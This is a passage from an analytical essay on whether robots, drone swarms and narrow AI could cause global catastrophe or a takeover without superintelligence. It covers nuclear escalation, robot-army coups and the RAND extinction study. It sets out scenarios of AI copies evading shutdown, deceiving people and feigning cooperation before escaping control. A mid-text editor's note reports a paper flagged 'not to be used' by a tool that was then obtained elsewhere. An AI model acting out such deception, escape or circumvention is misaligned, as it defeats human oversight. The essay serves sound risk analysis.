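The geometry is roughly right. At the 16 cubic centimetres per drone they assume, ten billion drones would take up 160,000 cubic metres. Their example hangar, at 76 by 180 by 19 metres, has a volume of about 260,000 cubic metres. Drones twice as bulky would need a second hangar, and the 82 billion drones in the earlier calculation would need about five, so storage would not stop an attacker who could make such drones.

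Nobody can make lethal insect-sized drones now. Engineers have built flying robots the size of a bumblebee, but Maas and colleagues doubt that machines so small could do much more than reconnaissance, because they have too little room for power, computing and a payload. The hangar claim depends on what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a *technology explosion*. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and they think this might make cheap, lethal, insect-sized drones possible.

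Drone production would have to speed up as well. At ten million drones a year, making 82 billion would take 8,200 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect an *industrial explosion*, in which robots build factories that build more robots. In their worked example, the stock of automated factories doubles about every two and a half years. If drone production started at ten million a year and doubled at that pace, the total would reach 82 billion after about 28 years. If production doubled every six months, a pace they consider possible, reaching that total would take about seven years.

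The hangar claim therefore depends on a great deal of intelligence, but mostly for research and manufacturing. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research to accelerate once AI reaches human level and keeps improving. Superintelligence might be necessary to invent the drones, but the finished drones could run on narrow AI, and a human could order their launch.

A burst of research that produced such drones would probably also produce better defences. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that building and operating a swarm is currently much cheaper than protecting against one, which suggests that attackers would benefit more. But they also want governments to develop protective technologies first, and today's costs are poor evidence about weapons and defences that do not exist. Their claim is best read as a warning about what very fast progress could allow, rather than an estimate of what an attacker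 could do today.

### Escalation to nuclear war

Maas and colleagues see far more potential for a global catastrophe in the combination of military AI and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons would cause the deaths, so the catastrophe would not require billions of robots. The American nuclear war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear planning, later recalled projections of up to 600 million deaths worldwide.

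A government might start a nuclear war deliberately because it thinks it can win by striking first. Maas and colleagues also describe three ways in which one might start unintentionally:

- in *inadvertent* escalation, a government acts on false information;
- in *catalytic* escalation, a third party provokes a war between two others by interfering with their nuclear systems;
- in *accidental* escalation, human and machine failures combine to cause a launch that nobody properly decided on.

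AI could contribute to any of these. It might take part in launch decisions, leave people less time to decide, or cause failures in supporting systems such as electricity grids. It might also spread false information, help hackers attack nuclear command systems, or make one country fear that another could destroy its weapons. Most of these dangers come from software, and robots matter mainly to the last one.

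Submarines are the clearest example. Several countries keep nuclear missiles at sea so that they could still retaliate after losing their weapons on land, which deters attacks. Maas and colleagues warn that cheap autonomous naval drones might become good enough to track the submarines. A country with such drones might believe it could destroy a rival's missiles before they were launched. The rival might fear this and launch its missiles before it lost them.

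The drones could make a government panic without firing at anything. They might not even have to work, since a government that wrongly believed its submarines were being followed would have the same reason to panic. Drones that loiter near missile bases could cause a similar misunderstanding, because a drone sent to monitor a rival's weapons looks much like one sent to prepare an attack on them. Narrow AI is enough to create these risks, and a mistaken belief about an opponent's AI may be enough too.

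Time pressure makes such mistakes more likely. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. If autonomous weapons speed up a conventional war, leaders may have less time to decide about nuclear weapons than Kennedy's colleagues had.

#### What stands in the way

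Few governments seem to want a machine to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Senior American defence officials have said they will always keep a human involved, and Maas and colleagues found no sign that China's military AI programmes were focused on automated launch. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which could launch missiles semi-automatically if it detected an attack and lost contact with the Kremlin, included a few human operators.

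An AI system that chooses nuclear targets also faces technical barriers, since it would need many reliable images of things such as mobile missile launchers, and these are hard to collect. But requiring a human to make the final decision does little to prevent inadvertent escalation, in which a human decides based on bad information.

A sceptic could reasonably object that this is a nuclear risk, not a robot risk. Nuclear war was possible long before autonomous drones, and a false alarm from an ordinary radar could start one. Robots contribute only to the extent that they make war more likely, and nobody has measured that effect. Maas and colleagues acknowledge that even the probability of nuclear war is extremely uncertain, because no all-out nuclear war has ever happened.

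Even a small increase in the risk of nuclear war could matter. As an invented example, suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, and autonomous weapons raise it to 1.1%. The chance of a war within 30 years would then be 28% instead of 26%. If the war killed 300 million people, that increase would amount to more than six million expected deaths. Autonomous weapons might also reduce the risk in some ways, for example by giving a government better information about what its opponent is doing.

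#### Whether a nuclear war would be existential

A large nuclear war would be a global catastrophe, but experts disagree about whether it could end humanity. Smoke from burning cities might block sunlight and ruin harvests, causing a *nuclear winter*. According to research that Maas and colleagues cite, a war with about 100 bombs could cut maize and wheat production in the US and China by about 20–40% for five years and put up to two billion people at risk of starvation. Other scientists dispute these nuclear winter models. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely even after a full-scale war with today's arsenals, but would become much more likely if explosive industrial growth made the arsenals far larger.

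Some analysts expect humanity to survive even a war that killed more than 99% of people. Others reply that the survivors might die out slowly or rebuild a much worse society. Turchin similarly treats robot swarms in a world war as one of several causes of collapse. On present evidence, robots without superintelligence could plausibly contribute to hundreds of millions of deaths through nuclear escalation, but it is much less certain that they could contribute to extinction this way.

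### Seizing power with a robot army

An existential catastrophe could leave most people alive. For example, a small group with a loyal robot army might permanently take away humanity's control over its future.

Rulers have always needed other people to enforce their orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even a dictator depends on supporters who can abandon or overthrow him. In August 1991, for example, a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If robots could do the work of soldiers and police, a ruler would no longer have to worry about human forces refusing orders.

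However, human refusal is not a dependable safeguard. In Beijing in 1989, a general refused to lead his army against protesters, and the government replaced him and used the troops anyway. Human soldiers can already be used against their fellow citizens, but replacing them with robots would remove the possibility of refusal, which sometimes prevents such attacks.

Controlling people also takes far fewer machines than killing them all. A common rule of thumb for suppressing an insurgency is 20 troops for every 1,000 inhabitants. If one robot could replace one soldier, controlling a country of 50 million people would take a million robots, and controlling the whole world would take 164 million. That is one five-hundredth of the 82 billion drones in the earlier calculation. The comparison is crude, because a robot that can patrol a street and make arrests is much harder to build than a small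 flying weapon.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways to get such an army. A head of government could order one openly. An insider at the company that makes the robots could hide instructions in their software, or a foreign enemy could hack the robots. A company at the forefront of an industrial explosion might build a new army from scratch. Plotters have to persuade or frighten many officers separately to win over a human army, but because of common-cause failure, they might take control of a robot army with one software update.

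#### How much AI a coup would need

The first step does not require superintelligence. In the version of their paper that the research organisation Forethought published online, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people could take complete control of a country using AI at "some intermediate level of capabilities". They expect this danger to arrive before the danger of an AI taking over by itself, because it would be easier for AI systems to help people who already have some power than to gain power starting with none.

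The term "intermediate" is vague, and current robots are not ready. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots in unfamiliar settings to that of an extremely drunk person, and guessed that manufacturers made about 10,000 humanoids a year. Building a million at that rate would take a century. Armed drones and automated surveillance could do part of the work sooner, but people would still have to guard prisoners, search buildings and repair the machines.

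A coup in one country would also fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Other countries would remain independent, some of them with nuclear weapons, and dictatorships usually end. To cause a permanent loss of control, the rulers would have to dominate the world and stop anyone from ever replacing them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could help with both. Explosive economic growth might let one country overtake all the others, and AI supporters could keep the same values indefinitely, whereas human supporters change their minds and die. But this argument depends on the same rapid progress as the hangar claim, and the "intermediate" AI that was enough for the coup may not be enough for permanent world domination.

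Plotters who replaced soldiers with robots would still depend on the engineers who maintain the machines, and any of these engineers might sabotage them or refuse to help. If the plotters used AI to replace the engineers too, they would have to trust the AI completely. Manufacturers could also design the robots to refuse unlawful orders, although this would protect people only if the plotters could not change the software.

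A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thinks such a coup would make it very easy for AI systems with goals of their own to take power, because the plotters could not easily use other people to control the AI. The commenter adds that if the AI handed power back to the plotters, that would be evidence that its developers had succeeded in making it obedient. If it kept power, it would have a government and an army that humans had assembled for it, and it might not have been intelligent enough to assemble them alone.

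---

*Note to the editor, not part of the section: I left out Turchin's own dollar and weight figures. The researcher reports that the tool marked his paper "not to be used" and said not to look for it elsewhere, and the copy supplied came from another address. His conditions and conclusion are taken from Maas and colleagues, and the cost and weight sums use other inputs. If the paper is cleared for use, his $300 billion estimate belongs under "How many drones it would take".*

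## The case that superintelligence is needed after all

A faulty update, a careless targeting program or a government with enough armed drones could kill a great many people without a superintelligence. Someone who accepts this can still argue that only a superintelligence could defeat humanity, either by killing everyone or by taking control permanently. The best arguments for this concern how AI improves, how people would fight back, and whether superintelligence will arrive before large numbers of robots.

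### An AI that could win could also improve itself

Many people who worry about AI expect a dangerous system to become far more intelligent before it does anything drastic. They reason as follows:

1. To defeat humanity, an AI would have to do something that no human can do today, such as invent a decisive new weapon.
2. To make itself more intelligent, an AI would only have to match a good AI researcher, which is easier.
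3. An AI that could improve itself would do so before attacking, because this would raise its chance of success.
4. Therefore, any AI able to defeat humanity would be a superintelligence by the time it attacked.

Some defenders of this argument compare AI to a pile of uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Suppose each split causes k more on average. After 1,000 rounds, a single split leads to about 21,000 splits per round if k is 1.01, but almost none if k is 0.99. A pile just below the threshold of k = 1 is therefore fairly harmless, while one just above it soon gives off many times a lethal dose of radiation. If AI behaves the same way, there will never be a system that is only just dangerous enough to defeat humanity.

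An AI that would probably win might still wait to become more capable before acting. With a 99% chance of winning, for example, it might wait another week if further improvement would cut its risk of failure from 1% to 0.0001%. Developers also tend to make each model much larger than the last, so they might skip the range of capability in which an AI is barely dangerous.

The uranium comparison holds only if each improvement makes the next one at least as easy. If improvements get harder, k falls below 1, and the AI might stop improving when it is dangerous but not superintelligent. Waiting is also risky for the AI, since its developers might discover its plans or replace it with a newer model. An AI that expected to be switched off next month might attack even if it was unlikely to succeed.

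People may be close to the least intelligent species that could build a technological civilisation, because the first species capable of it did so before a cleverer species could evolve. Similarly, the first AI able to destroy civilisation might be only just able to do it.

#### When people supply the goal and the plan

The self-improvement argument also assumes that the AI acts alone. Suppose instead that an intelligence agency has an AI that is brilliant at technical work but makes no long-term plans. The AI doesn't need to seek power or improve itself, because officials choose the objective, divide it into tasks, decide when to act and keep the project secret.

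Stuxnet, a computer program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, worked roughly this way. It had no aims of its own, and its makers supplied years of planning and intelligence work. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies worst-case outcomes from AI, has reviewed existential risks that arise from human decisions rather than from an AI acting independently. One example is a war of extinction in which people use AI that does exactly what they want.

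If this reply is right, the AI doesn't need goals of its own, but it may still need to be extremely capable. If no human expert can invent the decisive weapon, the AI that invents it must be better than the experts in at least that field, though it could be as narrow as AlphaFold. The reply is also more convincing for a permanent seizure of power than for extinction, because very few people want to kill everyone, including themselves.

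Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* tests the argument by assuming that runaway self-improvement and advanced nanotechnology are impossible, and that an AI can persuade people no better than the best human con artist. The AI's remaining advantages are speed, a near-perfect memory and better strategic planning. The essay gives it the hostile goal of making the Earth uninhabitable, and still finds serious danger.

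The essay's AI can do any intellectual task a human can, 100 times as fast, and plans better than people. That may make it a superintelligence by the ordinary definition. The essay shows that an AI might be dangerous without improving itself, but it is weaker evidence that an AI with only human ability could win.

### People would fight back

Another argument starts from what people would do once an attack began:

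1. People who noticed an attack would patch their software, cut the power, bomb data centres and destroy the machines.
2. They would keep adapting, so they would eventually find an answer to any plan that a human could have devised.
3. To defeat humanity, an attacker would have to overcome these efforts in every country for as long as the attack lasted.
4. Therefore, only an attacker that could out-plan humanity would win.

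This is probably the strongest of the arguments, because it concerns the hardest condition for any robot attack to meet, that nobody stops the machines in time. Relying on robots could even make an attacker easier to stop. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that people could see ordinary robot factories and attack them before they were finished. An AI also needs constant electricity, which humans can survive without, and it may depend on a few data centres that are vulnerable to air strikes and sabotage.

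#### Karnofsky's reply: numbers instead of genius

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humans without being cleverer than them. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely could do, and no more. Because training such a system takes far more computation than running it, whoever trained it could immediately run a huge number of copies.

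He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that each copy uses 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then supply

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work,

which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies working for one year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

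The result depends heavily on the inputs. If training took only 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, and running each copy took as much computing power as before, the same calculation would give about 32,000 copies. That is about the size of one large company's workforce and too few to be a rival population, although the number might grow.

Karnofsky accepts that people could switch off servers, so the AI copies would first need safe ones. They might bribe, deceive or threaten people into renting property for them, or make a company's computers appear to be doing their normal work. From there they could develop weapons, build military robots, or arrange for manufacturers to sell robots that the AIs could later take over. He asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation through the internet alone. Most people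 would find that alarming, even though none of the attackers was a genius or had a body on Earth.

Keeping the number of AIs small might not prevent this. Karnofsky borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If the world were full of computers that could run a human-level AI, a single escaped copy might rent or hack enough of them to multiply.

#### Would the copies work together?

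The main weakness in Karnofsky's reply is its assumption that the AIs would coordinate against people. One could object that rival companies and governments would also have AIs and could use them for defence. Karnofsky answers that this would not help if AIs in general had goals different from ours and were willing to join forces. He may be right, but he assumes the AIs' hostility in order to ask what would follow. If half the AIs stayed loyal to their owners, the attackers would face equally numerous and fast opponents.

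He also expects warning signs, but doubts that people would act on them in time. Rebels in a civil war often wait to fight until they have a real chance of winning, and AIs might do the same. This makes small incidents a less reliable warning, though they would still give people some time to improve their defences.

A population of 300 million human-level AIs might itself count as a superintelligence. Karnofsky's copies would do 300 million years of work in a single year, while the team of experts in Genewein and colleagues' strict definition would do 200,000 years of work if it had 20,000 members. But many problems cannot be split into millions of parts, and a crowd of competent engineers may never have the idea that one exceptional engineer would. If such a population does count, Karnofsky has described a way to build a superintelligence from human-level AIs, which leaves open whether anything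 less than superintelligence would endanger humanity.

#### Taking over one country first

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios* describes another way an AI might survive resistance without nanotechnology or vastly superhuman intelligence. The AI would first gain control of one country, perhaps through a human leader who secretly followed its advice. It would then build robots there, including humanoids that could operate machinery designed for people. Finally, it would attack other countries with a combination of biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drone swarms.

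A government could protect robot factories much better than a fugitive AI could. But the post estimates that building the robot economy might take only about a year, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that this economy would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy. If the robot economy began at 1% of that size, it would have to double every 55 days to get there in a year. It would take nearly 17 years if factories doubled every two and a half years, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's worked example, and more than three years even if they doubled every six months.

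The post acknowledges that hiding an economy of that size for years would be very difficult, and that the delay would give other AIs time to take over other countries. The argument from resistance therefore still holds, in a weaker form. An attacker might not have to be superintelligent, but if it weren't, it would need a large army of machines, a state to protect it or a great deal of luck.

Resistance also matters less if the attacker can do great harm without winning. The Axis powers lost the Second World War, but tens of millions of people died before they were defeated. Even if people would always eventually defeat an AI of human ability, a global catastrophe could happen first.

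### Superintelligence might come first

The remaining argument concerns timing:

1. A robot attack on all of humanity would require a vast number of capable robots.
2. Robots multiply slowly because they need factories, materials and repairs, whereas developers can improve AI quickly and copy it almost for free.
3. Therefore, a superintelligence will exist before there are enough robots.
4. By then, the superintelligence will be the real danger, whatever the robots could have done without it.

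The last step does not follow from the others. Arriving first would not make superintelligence necessary, since a person or a narrow program could still misuse the robots. The argument works only if a superintelligence would either take control itself or protect people so well that nobody else could use robots against them.

People also disagree about how slowly robots will multiply. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and their machines could maintain themselves and keep growing if every human died. They would have to run mines, power stations and chip factories as well as data centres. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, thinks there is less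 than a 10% chance of this within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

#### Why the forecasts differ

Cotra thinks poor software is the main reason humanoid robots are not very useful yet. If so, better AI could quickly make existing bodies more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just the right force, and a human body can work for decades and heal small injuries. A robot that needs a new elbow motor every week might be too expensive to use even if its software were perfect.

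Lee's experience as a reporter has made him cautious. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from a company called Starship were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He thinks maintenance costs and the low profit on each delivery may be part of the reason.

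The number of working robots depends heavily on how long each one lasts. Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 humanoids this year and double production every year. If the robots never wear out, there will be more than 100 million after 14 years and more than a billion after 17. If each lasts only a week, it will take about 20 years to have 100 million working at once, and factories will have to make more than five billion a year to keep that many running. No industry could plausibly keep doubling production for that long if its product broke within a week.

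Cotra and Lee also disagree about practical knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers know how particular machines behave. Cotra expects companies to train AI on much of this knowledge, since automating chip production would be profitable. She also expects AI to get better at learning unfamiliar jobs by trial and error.

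#### What the forecasts mean for the argument

Lee's forecast fits the timing argument better than Cotra's. He expects practical obstacles to slow robots much more than software, so AI might have the necessary intelligence long before it has enough robots. Cotra expects companies to automate physical and intellectual work in parallel, which leaves less time between the two. Both forecasts are evidence about how soon robots could replace human workers, but neither gives a date for superintelligence. They also differ enough that nobody should be confident about whether superintelligence or those robots will come first.

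Cotra's forecast also includes the possibility that superintelligence arrives while robots are still scarce and then invents a way to make many more. Very advanced AI in a data centre might direct people and existing robots in laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

Even if the timing argument is right, it applies only to extinction or a permanent takeover. An AI that had to survive without people would need machines that could replace them throughout the economy, but a lesser catastrophe would require far fewer and simpler machines. Armed drones, which countries already make in large numbers, might be enough to cause mass casualties as soon as next year, without superintelligence.

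### How a superintelligence might begin without robots

Fewer researchers defend the converse claim, that a superintelligence would need robots to be dangerous. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six abilities that could help an AI take over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them as improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, manipulating people, hacking, technological research and making money. Bostrom calls these "superpowers" only if they substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

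An AI could use all six through a computer. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build a system that helps to improve itself, and it eventually does most of this work alone. It then makes a long-term plan while pretending to be cooperative, and escapes human control if it has to. It acts openly only in the last phase, perhaps by killing people to remove opposition. Robots might be useful then, but the AI could already have acquired money, allies and technology without them.

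The computer scientist Ernest Davis questions whether greater intelligence would bring so much power. Bostrom notes that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity made humans far more powerful than other animals. Davis replies that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom expects the relation between a superintelligence and a human to resemble that between a human and a mouse. Davis suggests that it might be more like that between an elephant and a mouse, since an elephant has a much bigger brain but doesn't control what mice do.

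Davis's objection is a useful warning against equating intelligence with power. It is less reassuring about a system with all six of Bostrom's abilities, which by definition would be better at getting power than everyone else combined. The main question about such a system is whether anyone could build it.

#### People, networks and laboratories

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also think an AI could begin without a body. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that an AI could get people to help it by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them. Crime bosses have run their organisations from prison in similar ways. With an internet connection, an AI could also do anything a remote worker or hacker can.

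AI has already influenced what people do in some cases. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, though the model had not organised them. Language models have planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and one led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. These examples show that software can get people to go somewhere or defend a product they like. They are weak evidence that people would help an AI build a weapon, although people might help without knowing what they were working on.

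Yudkowsky and Soares think a capable AI could take over existing robots by hacking them or deceiving their owners, and that companies might put AI in charge of whole fleets. The longer superintelligence takes to arrive, the more robots there will be for it to use. But they think it might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

In Yudkowsky's best-known version of this idea, which Nintil quotes, the assistants unwittingly help make microscopic machines that can build better machines. According to The Spectator, the book accepts that a new superintelligence would probably need human help at first. Once it had the microscopic machines, it would no longer need that help.

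Nobody has built such machines, and Nintil thinks many readers reject the danger of AI because examples like this sound preposterous. Yudkowsky can reply that we can expect to lose to a much better player without knowing exactly how, as a chess beginner can against a grandmaster. Nintil answers that we know a great deal about the physical laws any plan would have to obey. Somebody in the tenth century could not have imagined an air conditioner because they lacked the physics, but modern scientists have far fewer gaps in their knowledge. An AI's detailed plans might surprise us, but we could still expect it to seek money, computers and human helpers, and we could guard against that.

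A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, treats it as an open question whether a hostile AI would defeat humanity. Today's systems probably could not. The 2026 International AI Safety Report said they cannot make humanity lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own, so this gap is less reassuring than it might seem.

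### RAND's extinction study

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, also worked on RAND's paper about hijacked robots. He explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. The team examined only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

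The team examined three possible methods:

| Method | Main obstacle | The team's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | More than 12,000 warheads could not reach everyone or irradiate all farmland | No plausible route to extinction |
| Engineered pandemic | Isolated communities would probably survive | Could not rule out extinction |
| Heating the planet with powerful greenhouse gases | Somebody would have to make hundreds of millions of tonnes of them in secret | A true extinction threat, though AI's role is unclear |

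Causing human extinction with a pandemic would be much harder than causing a global catastrophe. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of people. Even a disease that killed everyone it infected would not reach people who had cut themselves off, so an attacker would have to find them afterwards.

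The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's warning that an attacker might combine several methods. Survivors of one disaster would also be more vulnerable to the next.

According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of killing everyone;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
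- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep going without humans to maintain it.

None of these is explicitly superintelligence. A human could supply the objective and a careless company the access. But keeping a worldwide plot secret for long enough would probably take better planning than any organisation has ever shown, so the study gives some support to the view that extinction would require superintelligence. Vermeer calls every scenario "immensely challenging" and says none could happen by accident.

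Robots matter most to the last requirement. The Sociable explains that as people died, the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down, leaving the AI unable to pursue the survivors. Robots could keep the power on and pursue survivors. They could also replace human helpers earlier, since the report says an AI would need either people or generally capable robots to do its physical work.

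However, in some scenarios an AI may not need to survive without maintainers. Vermeer says some greenhouse gases last for hundreds or thousands of years. If an AI released enough of them, the planet would keep heating after the AI had stopped working.

#### Why an AI in control need not hurry

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, thinks the RAND team asked the wrong question. It argues that conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want, and instead show enough strength to make people give up. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million. The Netherlands then surrendered.

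An AI that had gained control could take as long as it liked. It could order some people to kill others, have workers build weapons under a pretext, or let the population decline. On this view, it hardly matters that the last few thousand people in hiding would be difficult to kill, because nobody would have the power to protect them. The Observatory also objects that a future AI would not be limited to the three methods the team chose.

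The point about time is good. Vermeer's team chose to study extinction, which was legitimate, but a permanent loss of control could happen long before extinction, or without it.

The Dutch example is less convincing than it looks, because the Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already invaded, not just to the aircraft that bombed Rotterdam. Hundreds of thousands of soldiers, police and officials then occupied the country until the Allies freed it five years later. A few deaths may be enough to obtain a surrender, but somebody has to enforce it, and an AI would need human collaborators or an enormous robot army to do that.

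### What robots would add

Robots matter to an advanced AI mainly because they could replace human labour. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* distinguishes between several outcomes that people often treat as one. An AI could kill everyone without robots if it didn't mind shutting down too. It could also rule the world without robots, by making people work for it. But if it wanted to survive without people, it would need machines that could do everything people now do for it.

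Those jobs are varied. Lee mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling through narrow spaces to connect cables. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody would still have to be there to do the rest. Cotra thinks millions of robots and only thousands of people might be able to sustain an AI civilisation. Lee thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions.

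An AI could depend on people without obeying them. Lee can imagine a society in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. He thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, although he hopes people would refuse to live that way. Until then, workers would still have some power over the AI, because they could stop repairing its power stations and replacing its chips. Once robots could do that work, a strike would no longer threaten the AI.

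Tiny self-copying machines could give an AI the same independence, perhaps sooner if a superintelligence invented them. Whether this would count as a takeover without robots depends partly on how "robot" is defined. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* describes such machines as microscopic robots, and they might fit the broad definition. If they do, Yudkowsky's superintelligence could begin its takeover without robots but would still need them before it could do without people.

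## How researchers and regulators divide the two risks

For the most part, different people make the rules for robots and for very capable AI. Standards committees and product inspectors deal with machines that might crush someone, while AI companies and a few new laws deal with models that might escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Researchers have divided the two risks in several other ways, each of which puts the same swarm of armed drones in a different category.

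### Sorting by how powerful the AI is

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort catastrophes by the AI's power and by who or what causes them. They thought public debate clustered around two poles, lost jobs and extinction by a superintelligence, and wanted to fill the space between. Their scheme has three main levels. Narrow AI includes what they call "robotic brains", such as the software of driverless cars and military drones. "Young AI" is cleverer than most people but not yet superintelligent. "Mature AI" has taken over the Earth. Part of their table looks like this:

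| Level of AI | Human error | Human terror | Humans accept a risk | AI with the wrong aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI today | Accident in critical infrastructure | AI in dangerous biotechnology | One side gains a decisive advantage | No entry |
| Robotic brains | Wrong command to robotic army | Slaughterbot swarms | Early adoption of untested AI | No entry |
| Young AI | No entry | No entry | No entry | AI kills humans for world domination |
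| Mature AI | No entry | No entry | No entry | AI that turns everything into paperclips |

Both robot attacks are listed under narrow AI, and people cause both. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not work on narrow AI, because narrow AI depends mainly on humans. Preventing a wrong command to a robot army, for example, calls for better military procedures, and research into an AI's motives would do little to help.

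Listing an event in the table does not mean it is likely. Turchin and Denkenberger count only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe, and Turchin doubted that swarms alone could threaten human survival.

#### The narrow-AI virus

Their most developed scenario is a computer virus that uses some narrow AI. It reads a person's email and writes messages in the style of that person's friends to persuade people to install it. It then adapts to many kinds of hardware. Once it has spread, driverless cars could hunt people, home robots could attack their owners and factories could produce toxic chemicals. A government might build such a virus to use against one enemy, as the makers of Stuxnet did, and then lose control of its spread.

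How bad this would be depends on what the virus infects. If it reached nuclear weapon controls, a few machines would be enough to cause a global catastrophe. Turchin and Denkenberger think a virus that affected only one kind of target would not cause extinction. Extinction might require many viruses at once, or a single virus that attacked billions of sophisticated and largely autonomous robots. RAND counts only millions of robots of any kind in use today.

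If these viruses improved gradually, antivirus companies could prepare for them, and owners could turn off the most vulnerable machines. A sudden breakthrough or a synchronised attack would leave much less time to respond.

A program that imitates someone's friends and adapts to unfamiliar machines would today probably run on a general-purpose language model, so the word "narrow" no longer describes it well. The scenario is still a good argument that a robot catastrophe would not require superintelligence, but it is a weaker argument that narrow AI would be enough.

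### Sorting by cause or intention

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, pay less attention to the AI's power and ask what drives people or machines towards disaster. They have four categories:

- *malicious use*, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm;
- *AI race*, in which competition pushes companies or armies to use unsafe AI;
- *organisational risks*, meaning accidents at the organisations that build and run AI;
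- *rogue AIs*, which people cannot control because the AIs are more intelligent than they are.

Autonomous weapons fall under the AI race category. An army might adopt them because its rivals do, even if every country would be safer without them. An accident in automated warfare might then escalate before anyone could intervene. Only the last category is about AI more intelligent than people, so most of the scheme does not depend on superintelligence.

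The categories help in choosing a remedy. Hendrycks and colleagues propose, for example, international coordination to address the AI race and legal liability for developers whose systems people misuse. But a single disaster can fit several categories. A drone swarm might exist because of an arms race, contain a bug because its maker was careless, and kill civilians because a terrorist stole it.

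*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only events that kill all or almost all humans. It sorts them by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether that was a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals or the AI itself. Intent to kill only some people counts, so a war that accidentally killed everyone would be classed as intentional. An event that fits more than one class goes into the first one it matches.

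Each class has a story to illustrate it, and robots have a large part in four of the five. In the story about states, governments guard their borders with tens of millions of drones programmed with "red lines". When one side crosses a line, the other side's drones retaliate automatically, which crosses another line. Leaders who want to reverse the process look weak to their own people, and the fighting spreads until almost everyone is dead. In the story about companies, robotics firms go to war with governments, and one firm uses drones to release a lethal disease. In the story where nobody intends to kill, robots gradually replace people as workers, consumers and voters. They find farmland more profitable for solar panels, and most of the remaining people starve.

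The drones in the first story must coordinate well, follow rigid rules and keep fighting while the people who would normally maintain them die, but they do not have to be cleverer than people. Critch and Tsimerman assume that mining, manufacturing and defence are already highly automated, which is the condition that Cotra and Lee disagree about. The five classes logically cover every possible case, because somebody either intended to kill or did not, but this does not show that any of the stories could happen.

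### Sorting by the kind of harm

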